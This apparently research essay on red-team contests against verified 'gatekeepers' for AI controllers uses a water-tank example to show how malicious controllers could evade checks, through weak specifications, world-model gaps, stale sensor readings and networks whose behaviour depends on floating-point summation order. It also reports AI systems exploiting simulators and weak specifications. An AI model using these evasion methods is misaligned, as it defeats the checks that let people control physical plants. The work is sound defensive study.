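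For neural networks, certificates would probably bring the biggest improvement. A certificate for the small tank network could list the two halves of the range and the bounds for each. A simple checker would recalculate the bounds and confirm that the halves together cover everything from 2 to 3 m, which would detect whether the verifier had skipped a half. A large network might need a huge number of pieces, so its certificate could be slow to check. Zhou and colleagues note that existing methods for producing these proofs are tied to particular verifiers. The VNN-COMP organisers hope eventually to require a proof with every claim that a property holds.

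Until then, verifiers can test themselves. ACT, one of the VNN-COMP tools, runs the network on sample inputs while calculating its bounds and checks that the results fall within them. A result outside the bounds reveals a bug. But an attacker could design a network that misbehaves only on inputs such sampling is unlikely to reach, as Zhou and colleagues did with their planted counterexamples.

Limits on what people can submit also help. Since August, Lean's kernel has by default rejected any whole number that takes up more than 128 MB of memory, partly to keep its arithmetic within a range its developers have tested thoroughly. A blue team could similarly reject networks with extremely large or small weights, which honest training seldom produces. This would make the gatekeeper less complete, but it would leave the red team fewer numerical faults to exploit.

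Limits like these have to be in the checker itself. After the Collatz disproof, some people suggested restricting the Lean feature Kumar had used to build it. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could write the proof file directly, without that feature. A checker must reject a bad proof by itself, and it should run in a separate process so that the attacker's program can't interfere with it. In a gatekeeper contest, the blue team should likewise assume that red teams will ignore the official tools for preparing submissions.

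If the blue team uses a public checker such as nanoda, someone may report a fault in it the day after the gatekeeper is frozen for a match. Any red team could then exploit the frozen version without doing its own research. The referee should still count the breach, because the simulated harm would be just as real and owners of actual plants also run outdated software. But the referee should record that the fault was already public, and then run the same submission against the updated checker.

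## How can a correct proof still permit harm?

Even a verifier with no faults can approve a harmful controller, because it proves only that the controller meets the specification in the world model. For the water tank, the proof shows that the level stays between 1.0 and 4.0 m if demand stays between 0.02 and 0.06 m a step. The specification may leave out a harm that nobody thought to write down, or its formal wording may not mean what its author intended. The world model may leave out something real. Ammann argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to audit these most carefully.

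### A harm that nobody wrote down

A tank starts at 2.50 m, and demand lowers it by a steady 0.05 m a step. A malicious controller alternates between requesting 0.10 m of inflow and requesting none, so the level alternates between 2.55 m and 2.50 m indefinitely. The level never comes near a limit, so the gatekeeper permits every request, but the inlet valve has to open or close at every step. If a step lasts one minute, the valve moves 1,440 times a day, and one built for 100,000 movements would wear out in about ten weeks. A controller that opened the valve every evening and closed it every morning would take 137 years to wear it out.

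The blue team could add a limit of 20 movements a day, but the red team could exploit it. A controller could make all 20 movements in the first 20 minutes and leave the valve set at 0.04 m. If demand then stayed at 0.02 m, a tank at 2.5 m would be full 75 minutes later, and the gatekeeper would have to break one of its rules.

The gatekeeper must therefore reserve some movements for the fallback. Under the worst possible demand, even the best fixed setting is sure to last only 75 steps, whatever the level, so the fallback alone could need about 19 movements a day. A limit of 40 would leave about 20 for the controller, and the valve would still last nearly seven years. The blue team has had to redo its proof to account for one harm that was missing.

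### A formal statement that means something else

The blue team could write the tank's limits in Lean, in whole centimetres, as h − 100 ≥ 0 and 400 − h ≥ 0. But if h is a natural number, Lean replaces any negative difference with 0, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Both conditions are then true at every level. At 450 cm, for example, 400 − 450 equals 0, so the second condition holds. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof that a controller that always adds 0.10 m meets this specification.

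The best evidence on how often such mistakes occur comes from mathematics, where researchers translate problems into Lean to test AI provers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five widely used collections of these problems in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (June 2026). They wrote programs that look for common hazards, such as subtraction on natural numbers or division by something that might be zero (Lean makes 2/0 equal to 0). The programs produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a mechanical certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a proof that the problem's conditions contradict each other.

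One problem in the audit asks for a proof that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5. For b = 3 the second formula should give 2, but in Lean 9 − 12 becomes 0 and the result is 5. No other value of b gives 2, so the true statement becomes false. An early version of another problem required that a repeating sequence have no period smaller than N. Zero is smaller than N, and shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so no sequence could satisfy the condition and any conclusion followed from it. The same would happen in the tank's proof if someone swapped the two limits and assumed that demand was at least 0.06 m and at most 0.02 m.

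The audit's totals can't be used as error rates, because the 4,833 findings are warnings, some of them false alarms, and the audit counted some problems several times by covering 13 overlapping versions of the five collections. ProverBench alone has 208 of the certified faults, more than half, and the programs flagged 199 uses of axioms there, which Lean accepts without proof. FormalMath, the largest collection, gives a better estimate, with 141 certified faults in 5,560 problems, or about one in 40. That rate is probably too low, because the programs can't check whether a statement means what its author intended.

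Careful human review doesn't remove all the errors in formal statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated and reviewed the main results of 50 papers, and AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. The paper also reports 511 corrections of this kind to FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements.

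A gatekeeper's specification can be impossible to satisfy or too weak, and the second mistake is harder to notice. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty problems that had been impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of them before the corrections; afterwards, one solved three and the other solved two. An impossible specification would make a gatekeeper refuse every controller, and the blue team would notice this the first time it tried a benign one. If the specification is too weak, benign controllers pass and everything seems to work.

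### Programs that meet a weak specification

AI systems have already found such weaknesses in formal statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Aristotle, an AI prover built by Harmonic, proved the formal statement of Problem 124, one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open questions. The statement was weaker than what Erdős had meant, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

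Software can pass verification and still give wrong answers if its specification is too weak. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) studied specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap is too large to climb. Its specification only requires the answer to be zero or more, so Dafny also verifies a program that always answers 0, even for a ladder that needs 462 extra rungs. In one group of specifications that a benchmark had labelled strong, 70.2% permitted two programs with different answers.

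Silva and colleagues also describe an attack on IronFleet, a verified distributed system, that closely resembles a red team's task. IronFleet's code made sure that a repeated request took effect only once, but its specification did not require this. Researchers disabled the safeguard with a small patch, and the sabotaged version still passed verification.

When an AI system writes both the program and the specification, a high pass rate may mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple programming tasks using other researchers' published method. On one benchmark, the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no formal statement of what the result should be. The example in the prompt had no such statement either, so the omissions don't necessarily show that the model was avoiding the work.

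The group's own method requires every program to refer to a separate specification, yet 11.5% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. *Re:Form* (2025) analyzes 115 failures by a small model trained to write Dafny and attributes 60 to weak specifications and only 4 to trivial ones. Most weak specifications therefore look like real attempts at the task, so they are harder to spot than trivial ones.

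### What the world model leaves out

In the earlier example of quiet nights, demand fell to 0.01 m, just below the range in the world model. If a repair crew shuts the main, demand falls further, to zero. When the tank is at 3.98 m, the gatekeeper permits an inflow of 0.04 m, because the model's minimum demand of 0.02 m would keep the level at 4.00 m. With no demand, the level reaches 4.02 m and the tank overflows.

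A malicious controller can't close the main, but it can keep the tank as full as the gatekeeper permits and wait. An honest controller that kept the level near 2.5 m might run for years without revealing the error.

The overflow goes no further, because the gatekeeper reads the level again at the next step and permits no more inflow. The error could be much larger if the gatekeeper approved a whole plan in advance. For example, a plan might add 0.02 m at each of 50 steps, starting from 3.9 m. Under the world model, the level would end between 1.9 and 3.9 m and the plan would be safe. But with no demand, the inflow would be enough to raise the level to 4.9 m.

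The blue team can fix this gap by allowing for zero demand, with very little downside. But it can't allow for everything, because every guarantee about a physical plant needs some assumption about its surroundings. If a burst main drew 0.15 m a step, the tank would drain even with the inflow at its maximum of 0.10 m, and no gatekeeper could keep the level above 1.0 m.

### Controllers that exploit simulators

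Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by rewarding good results, often finds gaps in a world model even when that isn't the goal. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained controllers for a soft robotic fish in a simplified simulation of water. In the simulation, thrust depends only on the tail's speed, which is proportional to stroke size times frequency. A 30° stroke once a second therefore gives the same thrust as a 3° flutter ten times a second. Real fish rely on large strokes that shed vortices, but the simulation doesn't model vortices. When the controller could move the tail freely, it settled on a rapid flutter.

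Maloney and colleagues had measured the water's effect only for strokes between 1 and 4 Hz, so they limited the frequency of the tail's movements. The limited controller swam in a real pool without further training and came within 5 cm of 11 of 22 fixed targets. The researchers never tried the unlimited controller on the real fish, so nobody knows whether the flutter would have failed. A gatekeeper could likewise refuse any action outside the range in which someone has checked the world model.

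A world model can also predict well on average and still be easy to exploit. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained walking controllers inside world models, which were neural networks that had learned to predict a four-legged robot's motion. The training data came from 10,000 moments of successful walking and included no falls. Some of the controllers fell in at most 0.2% of runs in the world model, but in all 80 runs of a conventional physics simulation.

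Singh then adjusted an existing learned simulator in 18 ways, using data from the physics simulation. All 18 versions predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced controllers that failed to walk. The study was done by an independent researcher and covered only one robot and one gait, with no real hardware. Still, it gives a reason not to accept a world model just because it fits recorded data well. Someone designing a malicious controller would look for situations that the recordings don't include.

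Such exploits have a long history. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects early examples, including simulated creatures that pushed themselves into the ground between two time steps so that the physics program would throw them upwards. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, add others:

- In 2002, an evolutionary algorithm had to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal. It built a radio receiver instead, which picked up signals from nearby computers.
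- In 2018, a controller trained in a learned model of the game Doom found movements that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. The real game has no such effect.
- In 2020, agents playing hide-and-seek pushed ramps through the walls of their simulated world and rode on top of boxes.

A more recent case comes from solar panel design. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, asked an AI system to arrange panels to collect the most sunlight. The system first left some panels floating in mid-air. After the researchers ruled that out, it used slivers less than a millimetre wide, whose shadows the simulator failed to register. The researchers had to repeatedly correct the simulator and restart the search. None of these systems was searching for ways to do damage, so a red team that sets out to do damage should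 find such gaps more easily.

### Whether harm outside the specification counts as a breach

If a red team wears out the valve while the level stays within its limits, the blue team will say that the gatekeeper worked, because it was only meant to keep the level between 1.0 and 4.0 m. A proof can rule out only the harms that someone has specified. But if any kind of damage counted, red teams might spend the match looking for problems like noisy pumps and high electricity bills instead of errors in the proof.

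The red team will answer that the town has to buy a new valve whether or not the controller violated its specification, and that the purpose of the contest is to find bad specifications. If only violations counted, a blue team would do best to promise very little. It could keep a perfect record by proving only that the level of a 4 m tank stays below 10 m.

The blue team's argument is good when somebody else, such as the plant's owner, wrote the specification. If the team correctly proves that a controller meets it, the team has done its job, and the owner is responsible for the missing valve rule. The argument is much weaker when the blue team wrote the specification itself. The mistakes in the Annals translations and the Dafny benchmarks suggest that red teams should attack specifications at least as much as verifiers. Harm outside the specification should therefore count, as long as the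 red team can't define harm afterwards.

### A separate definition of harm

The organisers can write their own definition of harm before the match, in terms that the referee can measure. For the tank, it might include any water over the rim, more than 40 valve movements in a day, and a level below 1.5 m for more than an hour, which would leave too little water for the fire service. Anything on the list is a breach, even if the blue team's specification permits it. A red team doesn't score for finding a harm that isn't on the list, but the organisers can publish the finding and add that harm for the next match.

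If the whole list were public, every blue team would copy it into its specification, and the contest would only test whether they had copied it correctly. The owner of a real plant also rarely has a complete list to hand over. The organisers should therefore keep a few items secret until the blue teams have frozen their gatekeepers, and then show everyone the full list. The red teams could then target the secret items without the blue teams adapting to them. To prove that they hadn't changed the list, the organisers could start by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered a word.

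Comparing a gatekeeper's results on the published and secret parts of the list would also be worthwhile. *SpecBench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for AI coding agents, which can see one set of tests but not a second set that combines the same features in more realistic ways. Every leading agent does about as well as possible on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grows by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. Similarly, a gatekeeper that prevented all the published harms but few of the secret ones would have been designed to prevent the harms on the published list rather than to keep the plant safe.

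Secrecy can be unfair, because a team can lose for breaking a rule it had no way of knowing. Benchmarks for coding agents have had this problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, some because their hidden tests enforce requirements that the task omits and nobody could reasonably infer. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, among audited problems that models often failed in that earlier benchmark, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

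A secret harm for the tank might be water that stays in it too long and goes stale. A water engineer would probably think of this, but a team of logicians might not. To make such items fair, the organisers could give every blue team the same documents, such as the valve's data sheet and the health rules for stored water, and keep secret only harms that follow from them. They could also ask a few outside engineers to read the documents and list the harms they would expect, then drop any secret item that most of them missed. They should also build a simple gatekeeper that prevents every harm on the list and still lets benign controllers work, to confirm that this is possible. Teams with experience of water systems would still have an advantage, as they would at a real plant.

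### Testing specifications and world models

Blue teams can find many of these gaps before the match. The simplest test is to check whether the specification accepts examples of good behaviour and rejects examples of bad behaviour. Vempaty and colleagues describe one such check, Post2Exe, which turns a specification into a program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs. For the tank, the blue team could collect records of past floods, dry taps and worn valves and confirm that the specification rules out every one. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) similarly uses hidden tests to grade specifications written by AI agents. But these tests catch only harms that somebody already has an example of.

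Mutation testing needs fewer examples. A tool makes small changes to a program and checks whether the changed versions still pass. If a benign tank controller still passes after a change that makes it move the valve at every step, the specification doesn't protect the valve. Silva and colleagues used mutations to find their weak specifications. The security company Certora (2025) has used mutations to score contests in which people write specifications for blockchain programs. Participants earned more for catching a planted fault that few others caught, and much more for catching a real vulnerability.

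Silva and colleagues also certify a specification as strong if it permits only one output for each input. That test doesn't suit a gatekeeper, which has to leave the controller a choice of safe actions, and it doesn't check that the permitted output is the intended one. So when a changed controller passes, a person still has to decide whether the new behaviour is harmful or just different.

Other tools look for contradictions in specifications. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, lets an AI agent submit a formal proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications can't all hold at once. Such a proof would show the tank's blue team that its limit on valve movements conflicted with its limits on the level, but not that a limit was missing.

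AI reviewers are getting better at comparing a formal statement with its plain-language version, but this comparison will not reveal a harm that neither version mentions. In the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors in a test set, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. The newer models that checked the Annals translations found errors that human reviewers had missed, and nobody has reported another error since the dataset's release.

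Just writing a formal specification can also reveal mistakes. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that a contest to verify parts of the Rust programming language found an incorrect result in one operation and several documentation errors, but no new memory-safety flaws.

A good way to test a world model is to train a controller to find its errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat this as a game between a model and an adversarial controller. They prove that finding the worst controller is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the model's error. In their experiments, models trained this way made errors 1.5 to 2.2 times smaller in the situations that mattered most. A red team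 could use the same method by rewarding a controller whenever the blue team's world model and the referee's simulation disagree. However, the method needs something more accurate to compare the model with. If the blue team's model and the referee's simulation both leave out the closed main, no controller trained this way will expose the omission.

The gatekeeper can also keep checking the world model while the plant is running, which is one of the aims of Ammann's programme. The tank's gatekeeper can work out the demand after every step, as the referee does after a breach. If the model rules out that level of demand, as it does when demand is zero, the gatekeeper should raise an alarm and shut off the inflow. If the tank is at 3.5 m when demand stops, the alarm comes with almost half a metre to spare. A malicious controller would make sure the tank was at 3.98 m, where the alarm comes one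 step too late.

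## How can the running system differ from what was verified?

A proof is about a mathematical object, but the running system is a machine with its own arithmetic, timing, sensors and actuators. Suppose the tank's gatekeeper receives each level reading one step late, so it reads 3.91 m when the level has already risen to 3.98 m. It permits an inflow of 0.10 m because, even at the lowest demand of 0.02 m, the level would reach only 3.91 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 3.99 m. If demand is then at its lowest, the level actually reaches 4.06 m and the tank overflows. This can happen even though the verifier, the specification and the world model are all correct, because the proof holds only if h is the present level, and the interface supplied an old one.

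### Delays, units and data formats

A malicious controller may be able to cause the delay itself. If the gatekeeper reads the level, passes it on and waits for a request, and the controller takes a whole step to answer, the gatekeeper will check the request against an old level. The gatekeeper can prevent this by reading the sensor again when the request arrives, but its own check also takes time. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) cites limits on the total delay from sensor to actuator: about 100 milliseconds for a self-driving car, a few milliseconds for the inner control loop of a quadcopter, and 100 microseconds for a fusion reactor. A run-time gatekeeper has to fit its check into the time left by the sensors, controller and actuators, which is easy for a tank with one-minute steps and very hard for a reactor.

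The running system can also differ in how it converts measurements into the network's inputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between the quantities people care about and the numbers a network receives. Suppose the blue team verified a network that expects the level divided by 4, but the installed software divides it by 5. When the level is 3.9 m, the software sends 0.78, which the network treats as 3.12 m.

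Data formats cause similar trouble. A sensor that stores the level in centimetres in a single byte can count only to 255 before restarting from 0. At 3.99 m it would report 1.43 m, and the gatekeeper would permit the full inflow into an almost full tank. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) recall in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that errors in converting between number types have caused the loss of a $370 million rocket and, through a faulty air-defence missile, the deaths of soldiers.

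Ordinary testing should catch wrong units and overflowing bytes quickly, because they distort the readings under any controller. An attacker would prefer a fault that only a specially built controller can trigger, and neural network arithmetic has some faults of this kind.

### Sums that depend on their order

The usual 64-bit floating-point format for fractions keeps 53 binary digits, so it can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³. The order of operations can therefore change the result. Working from left to right, a computer using this format calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ as 0, because the 1 is lost in the first addition, but it calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 as 1. Precision can also change the result, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit one.

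A neural network adds long lists of numbers at every layer. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the batch size (how many inputs the machine handles at once). Rounding can make the total depend on that order, so two machines can load the same network and get different results.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A *theoretically sound* verifier is right about the network as computed in exact arithmetic, while a *practically sound* one is right about every output the deployed network could produce. Rounding a verifier's bounds outward gives only theoretical soundness. The paper proves that such bounds can exclude a result a real machine produces, unless the verifier adds the numbers in a suitable order. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't reliably give the worst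 case, and the researchers suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable in general.

One test of existing tools used five versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, each with hidden behaviour. The machine and its software determined whether the behaviour appeared, regardless of the input image. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, and another did the reverse. The behaviour of the other three depended on the order in which numbers were added. On a GPU with the same software library, one of these three scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

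Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. All ten configurations missed the hidden behaviour in two of the networks. One responded to precision, and for each configuration the team used the version that misbehaved at a precision the verifier wasn't using. The other was the hardest of the three networks that responded to order. Every configuration caught the easiest of those three. Four also caught the middle one, which the team attributes to luck.

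Missing the precision network is the more serious failure, because that network misbehaved on ordinary hardware. The hardest order network behaved correctly in all eight environments tested, though it might not in others. The verifiers' developers could reply that their tools claim only to analyse the exact network, and did so correctly. That is a reasonable defence of a research tool, but it would not help the owner of a plant that the network damaged.

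A controller can recognise its surroundings from the order in which the machine adds numbers. The verifier's model leaves this order out, so the controller can evade the verifier even if the verifier considers every possible input. More careful arithmetic in the verifier would have stopped the malicious networks of Zombori and colleagues, but it would not stop these controllers, because they exploit a difference between exact arithmetic and the arithmetic of the machine that runs them.

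An earlier attack, described in Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), used honestly trained networks. They had a verifier certify that no sufficiently small change to an image would alter its classification. They adjusted each image's brightness until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched for a small change that broke the guarantee on a running network. They tried 64 images with each of five standard ways of running the networks and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of those successes, 32 came from a fast GPU method with larger rounding errors. A second, more conservative verifier did not certify any of the adjusted images it was tried on, but they got a false certification from it too once they could choose the network's design and weights.

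A run-time gatekeeper avoids most of this problem. The tank's gatekeeper checks the number the controller actually requests, so it doesn't matter how the controller's machine computed it. The problem mainly affects gatekeepers that approve a whole network in advance and then let it run unsupervised.

### Making the proof cover the arithmetic

One repair is to allow for the rounding explicitly. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for networks that classify images. Such a network gives each class a score. Let m be the top class's lead over a rival, and suppose that changing the image by up to ε can reduce this lead by at most Lε. In exact arithmetic the classification is then safe if m > Lε for every rival. Murray requires

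m > Lε + E

where E is a proven upper limit on the rounding errors in the lead, before and after the change. The limit holds whatever order the machine adds the numbers in.

Murray's experiments also show that altering a network's weights can produce false certificates that he did not find in honestly trained networks. He tested an existing, formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic. For three honestly trained networks, he found no false certificates among the ordinary test images for changes of the usual size. He then altered the weights of the digit network, which reduced its accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The existing certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. His own certifier approves none of the images for the altered network.

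The extra allowance reduces the share of certified images much more for some networks than for others. For the honest digit network, the share falls from 95.74% to 95.50%. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, it falls from 46.12% to 18.90%, or to 32.95% with higher-precision measurements. In 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies nothing. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The theory also doesn't cover hardware-specific code or operations that a machine merges to save time. Murray had to avoid the TensorFlow library in his tests because it replaces some extremely small numbers with zero.

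A blue team could fix the order of addition instead. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation would be practically sound if the machine always followed one known order and the verifier used the same order, precision and rounding. At present a verifier often can't determine the order. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging neural networks, doesn't record it.

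In the past, fixing the order of additions slowed GPUs, with reported losses of up to 20%. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, changed a compiler so that it always adds numbers in the same balanced pattern, first in pairs and then in pairs of pairs. Of 27 test programs, 19 ran within 10% of the speed they reached when the compiler could choose the order. They also built a sound checker that decides whether two compiled GPU programs give bit-for-bit identical results.

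Developers have ordinary reasons to want this. Yang and colleagues cite measurements in which the batch size and the number and type of GPUs changed a language model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points. But their checker compares GPU programs with each other, so a blue team would still have to write a verifier that follows the same order. The checker also reads assembly code, which the manufacturer's software then translates into machine code. A driver update can change that translation and therefore the results.

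*TAO* (2025) allows for differences between machines by checking that each operation's result falls within a tolerance. This could confirm that a machine ran roughly the right network, but it may not be enough against a malicious controller, which could turn a tiny, permitted difference into a completely different action.

Whole numbers avoid the problem of order because they give the same sum in any order, as long as the total fits in the memory set aside for it. The tank's gatekeeper could work in millimetres and check that h + u − 20 ≤ 4,000. Jia and Rinard suggested a similar approach for neural networks. Kresse and Lampert have since trained controllers for five simulated walking and running robots that do their internal calculations only in whole numbers. These matched ordinary controllers even though each weight took up just two or three bits, enough for at most eight values. Whole-number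 arithmetic may therefore reduce a controller's performance very little, at least in simulation.

Using integers does not close the gap completely. Kresse and Lampert's system still used floating point to convert its sensor readings to integers, so the blue team would have to verify that step separately. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) warns that designers must also balance range and precision against the risk of overflow. Integers don't make the proof easier to find, either. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that checking linear limits on a fixed-precision network is NP-complete, as it is for one with exact arithmetic, so no known method is fast on every network.

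The most direct fix is to verify the code that will run. General software verifiers can already reason about floating-point programs, including the effects of rounding. For example, the function x / (|x| + 1) never falls as x increases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at 15 and slightly less at 15.000003. Manino and colleagues tried eight such verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools were right on 11%, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. The study used the tools' 2024 settings, and AI has since made proofs about compiled code much easier to produce, so these figures probably understate what a blue team could do now.

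### Code that the proof doesn't cover

A verified program also depends on other software, and attackers can target that instead. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression software, in the Lean language. They proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described a Claude agent's attack on the program. The tester first removed the proofs and documentation, in case the agent gave up on code it knew was verified.

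The agent ran 105.8 million tests in about 19 hours, using tools that repeatedly alter an input file and check for crashes. It found no memory errors in the verified code, which is impressive because other versions of zlib have had such errors for decades. But it found two flaws elsewhere.

One error was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. For the largest possible 64-bit n, this sum wrapped around to 23, so the program could write far more data than the reserved memory could hold. A 156-byte archive could trigger the error, which affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

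The other flaw was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. The reader tried to reserve as much memory as the archive's declared file size without checking that size, so a tiny archive that declared exabytes of data crashed it. In a gatekeeper contest, the code that loads a submitted controller would carry a similar risk because it handles the attacker's file before the verifier has examined anything. A blue team could easily forget to verify that code.

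Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on a mismatch inside Lean. Lean's function for extracting part of a text has both a logical definition, used in proofs, and compiled code, used in running programs. When asked for a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean's native_decide option lets a proof use the result of running compiled code, so Trail of Bits could prove that an empty text was equal to a non-empty one and derive the theorem from that contradiction.

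Lean's developers corrected the memory-safety part of the fault in about three hours and the mismatch within five days. Use of the option can also be detected, because Lean lists the reliance on compiled code among a proof's axioms. A blue team that accepts certificates in Lean should reject any that use the option, or else count the compiler as part of its trusted computing base.

### What blue teams can do

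The first step is to declare the trusted computing base in full. For lean-zip, an accurate declaration would have included the runtime and the archive reader, so the defenders would have known to check them. Jia and Rinard ask verifier developers to state what they require of the machine that runs the network. A blue team should similarly name the processor, software versions, precision, batch size, sensor accuracy and longest delay that it assumes. The referee should run accepted controllers in exactly that environment. Running them in a few others would also be useful, because the owner of a real plant will eventually replace the computer.

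The blue team must also ensure that the plant runs the verified network. It can publish the cryptographic hash of the verified file and have the plant refuse to load any file with a different hash. This protects the weights, but the plant's arithmetic could still differ from what the verifier assumed. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a network once, in Lean, and uses that description for both running and verifying it. This removes file conversions that could make the running network differ from the verified one. *TorchLean* explicitly marks its GPU code as still unverified.

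Sensor readings need a time stamp and a counter that the controller cannot alter, so that the gatekeeper can reject old readings. A stuck sensor is harder to detect, since it may keep sending 2.50 m with a new time stamp. After an inflow of 0.10 m the level should rise by at least 0.04 m, so an unchanged reading ought to raise an alarm. But a malicious controller could request an inflow of 0.06 m at every step. An unchanged reading would then imply a demand of 0.06 m, which the world model allows. If demand were really 0.02 m, the tank would overflow after 38 steps without any alarm. A second, independent sensor would reveal the problem.

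Where some delay is unavoidable, the blue team can leave a margin. Jia and Rinard warn against choosing one by feel: a faulty verifier's approval of changes up to 0.1 doesn't guarantee safety even up to 0.09999. A margin has to come from a proven limit on the error, as Murray's does. The tank's level can rise by at most 0.08 m in a step, with full inflow and the lowest demand, and fall by at most 0.06 m. If a reading h may be one step old, the gatekeeper should therefore permit u only if

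h + u − 0.02 ≤ 3.92 and h + u − 0.06 ≥ 1.06

At a reading of 3.91 m, this permits an inflow of at most 0.03 m. If the level is actually 3.98 m, it rises no higher than 3.99 m. When the gatekeeper refuses a request near the top, its fallback of no inflow is still safe because it can't raise the level. Near the bottom, the gatekeeper should switch to the 0.06 m fallback when the reading drops below 1.12 m instead of 1.06 m.

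The margin only slightly narrows the range of readings in which the gatekeeper permits every request, from 1.06–3.92 m to 1.12–3.84 m. Other errors require a larger margin. If the pump can deliver 5% more than requested and the sensor can be wrong by 1 cm, the margin at the top has to grow from 0.08 to 0.10 m. Each further step of delay would require at least another 0.08 m, so the gatekeeper must still check the age of every reading before it relies on the margin.

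## How should a breach be scored?

A red team that floods the tank by exploiting a late sensor reading has found a real fault, but the rules have to say whether it scores. A run could count as a breach if it meets four conditions:

- The gatekeeper accepted the controller, or the harmful action, in the exact version that the blue team froze before the match.
- The result is on the organisers' list of harms.
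- The referee can repeat the run from a recorded seed.
- Everything outside the controller stayed within the assumptions that the organisers approved.

The organisers should reject any assumption that the controller itself can break, such as a promise that sensor readings are always up to date.

The referee may need to repeat a run more than once. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one planted flaw crashed its program only on the second execution. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, but Zhang and colleagues found that some teams' systems ran each proof only once and discarded valid ones that hadn't caused a crash. A fault in a gatekeeper's timing could be just as intermittent, so the red team should state how many runs the referee needs.

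If the blue team's claim is probabilistic, nobody should be able to choose the random seed. SMT-COMP, an annual competition for programs that decide whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, computes its seed by adding a number from each entrant to 100 times the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index on a date fixed in advance. The organisers therefore can't control the seed.

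### Near misses and harm outside the assumptions

Engineers use a number called robustness to measure how close a run came to breaking a rule. A small positive value means the run nearly broke the rule, and a negative value shows how badly the run broke it (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*). For the tank, robustness is the smallest margin between the level and either limit during the run. A run that peaks at 3.97 m has a robustness of 0.03 m, and one that peaks at 4.06 m has −0.06 m.

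Red teams can use this number to guide their search, but a low value shouldn't earn points. The tank's gatekeeper correctly lets a controller fill the tank to exactly 4.00 m, where the robustness is zero. Awarding points for near misses would push blue teams towards unnecessarily wide margins.

A harmless run deserves some credit if it contradicts the gatekeeper's prediction. Suppose the gatekeeper permits an inflow because it predicts that the level can't exceed 3.50 m, and the level reaches 3.53 m. No water is lost, but the gatekeeper has an error that might cause a flood nearer the rim. For example, the organisers could award such a run a tenth of the points for a breach, and the rest if the team uses the error to cause a flood before the match ends.

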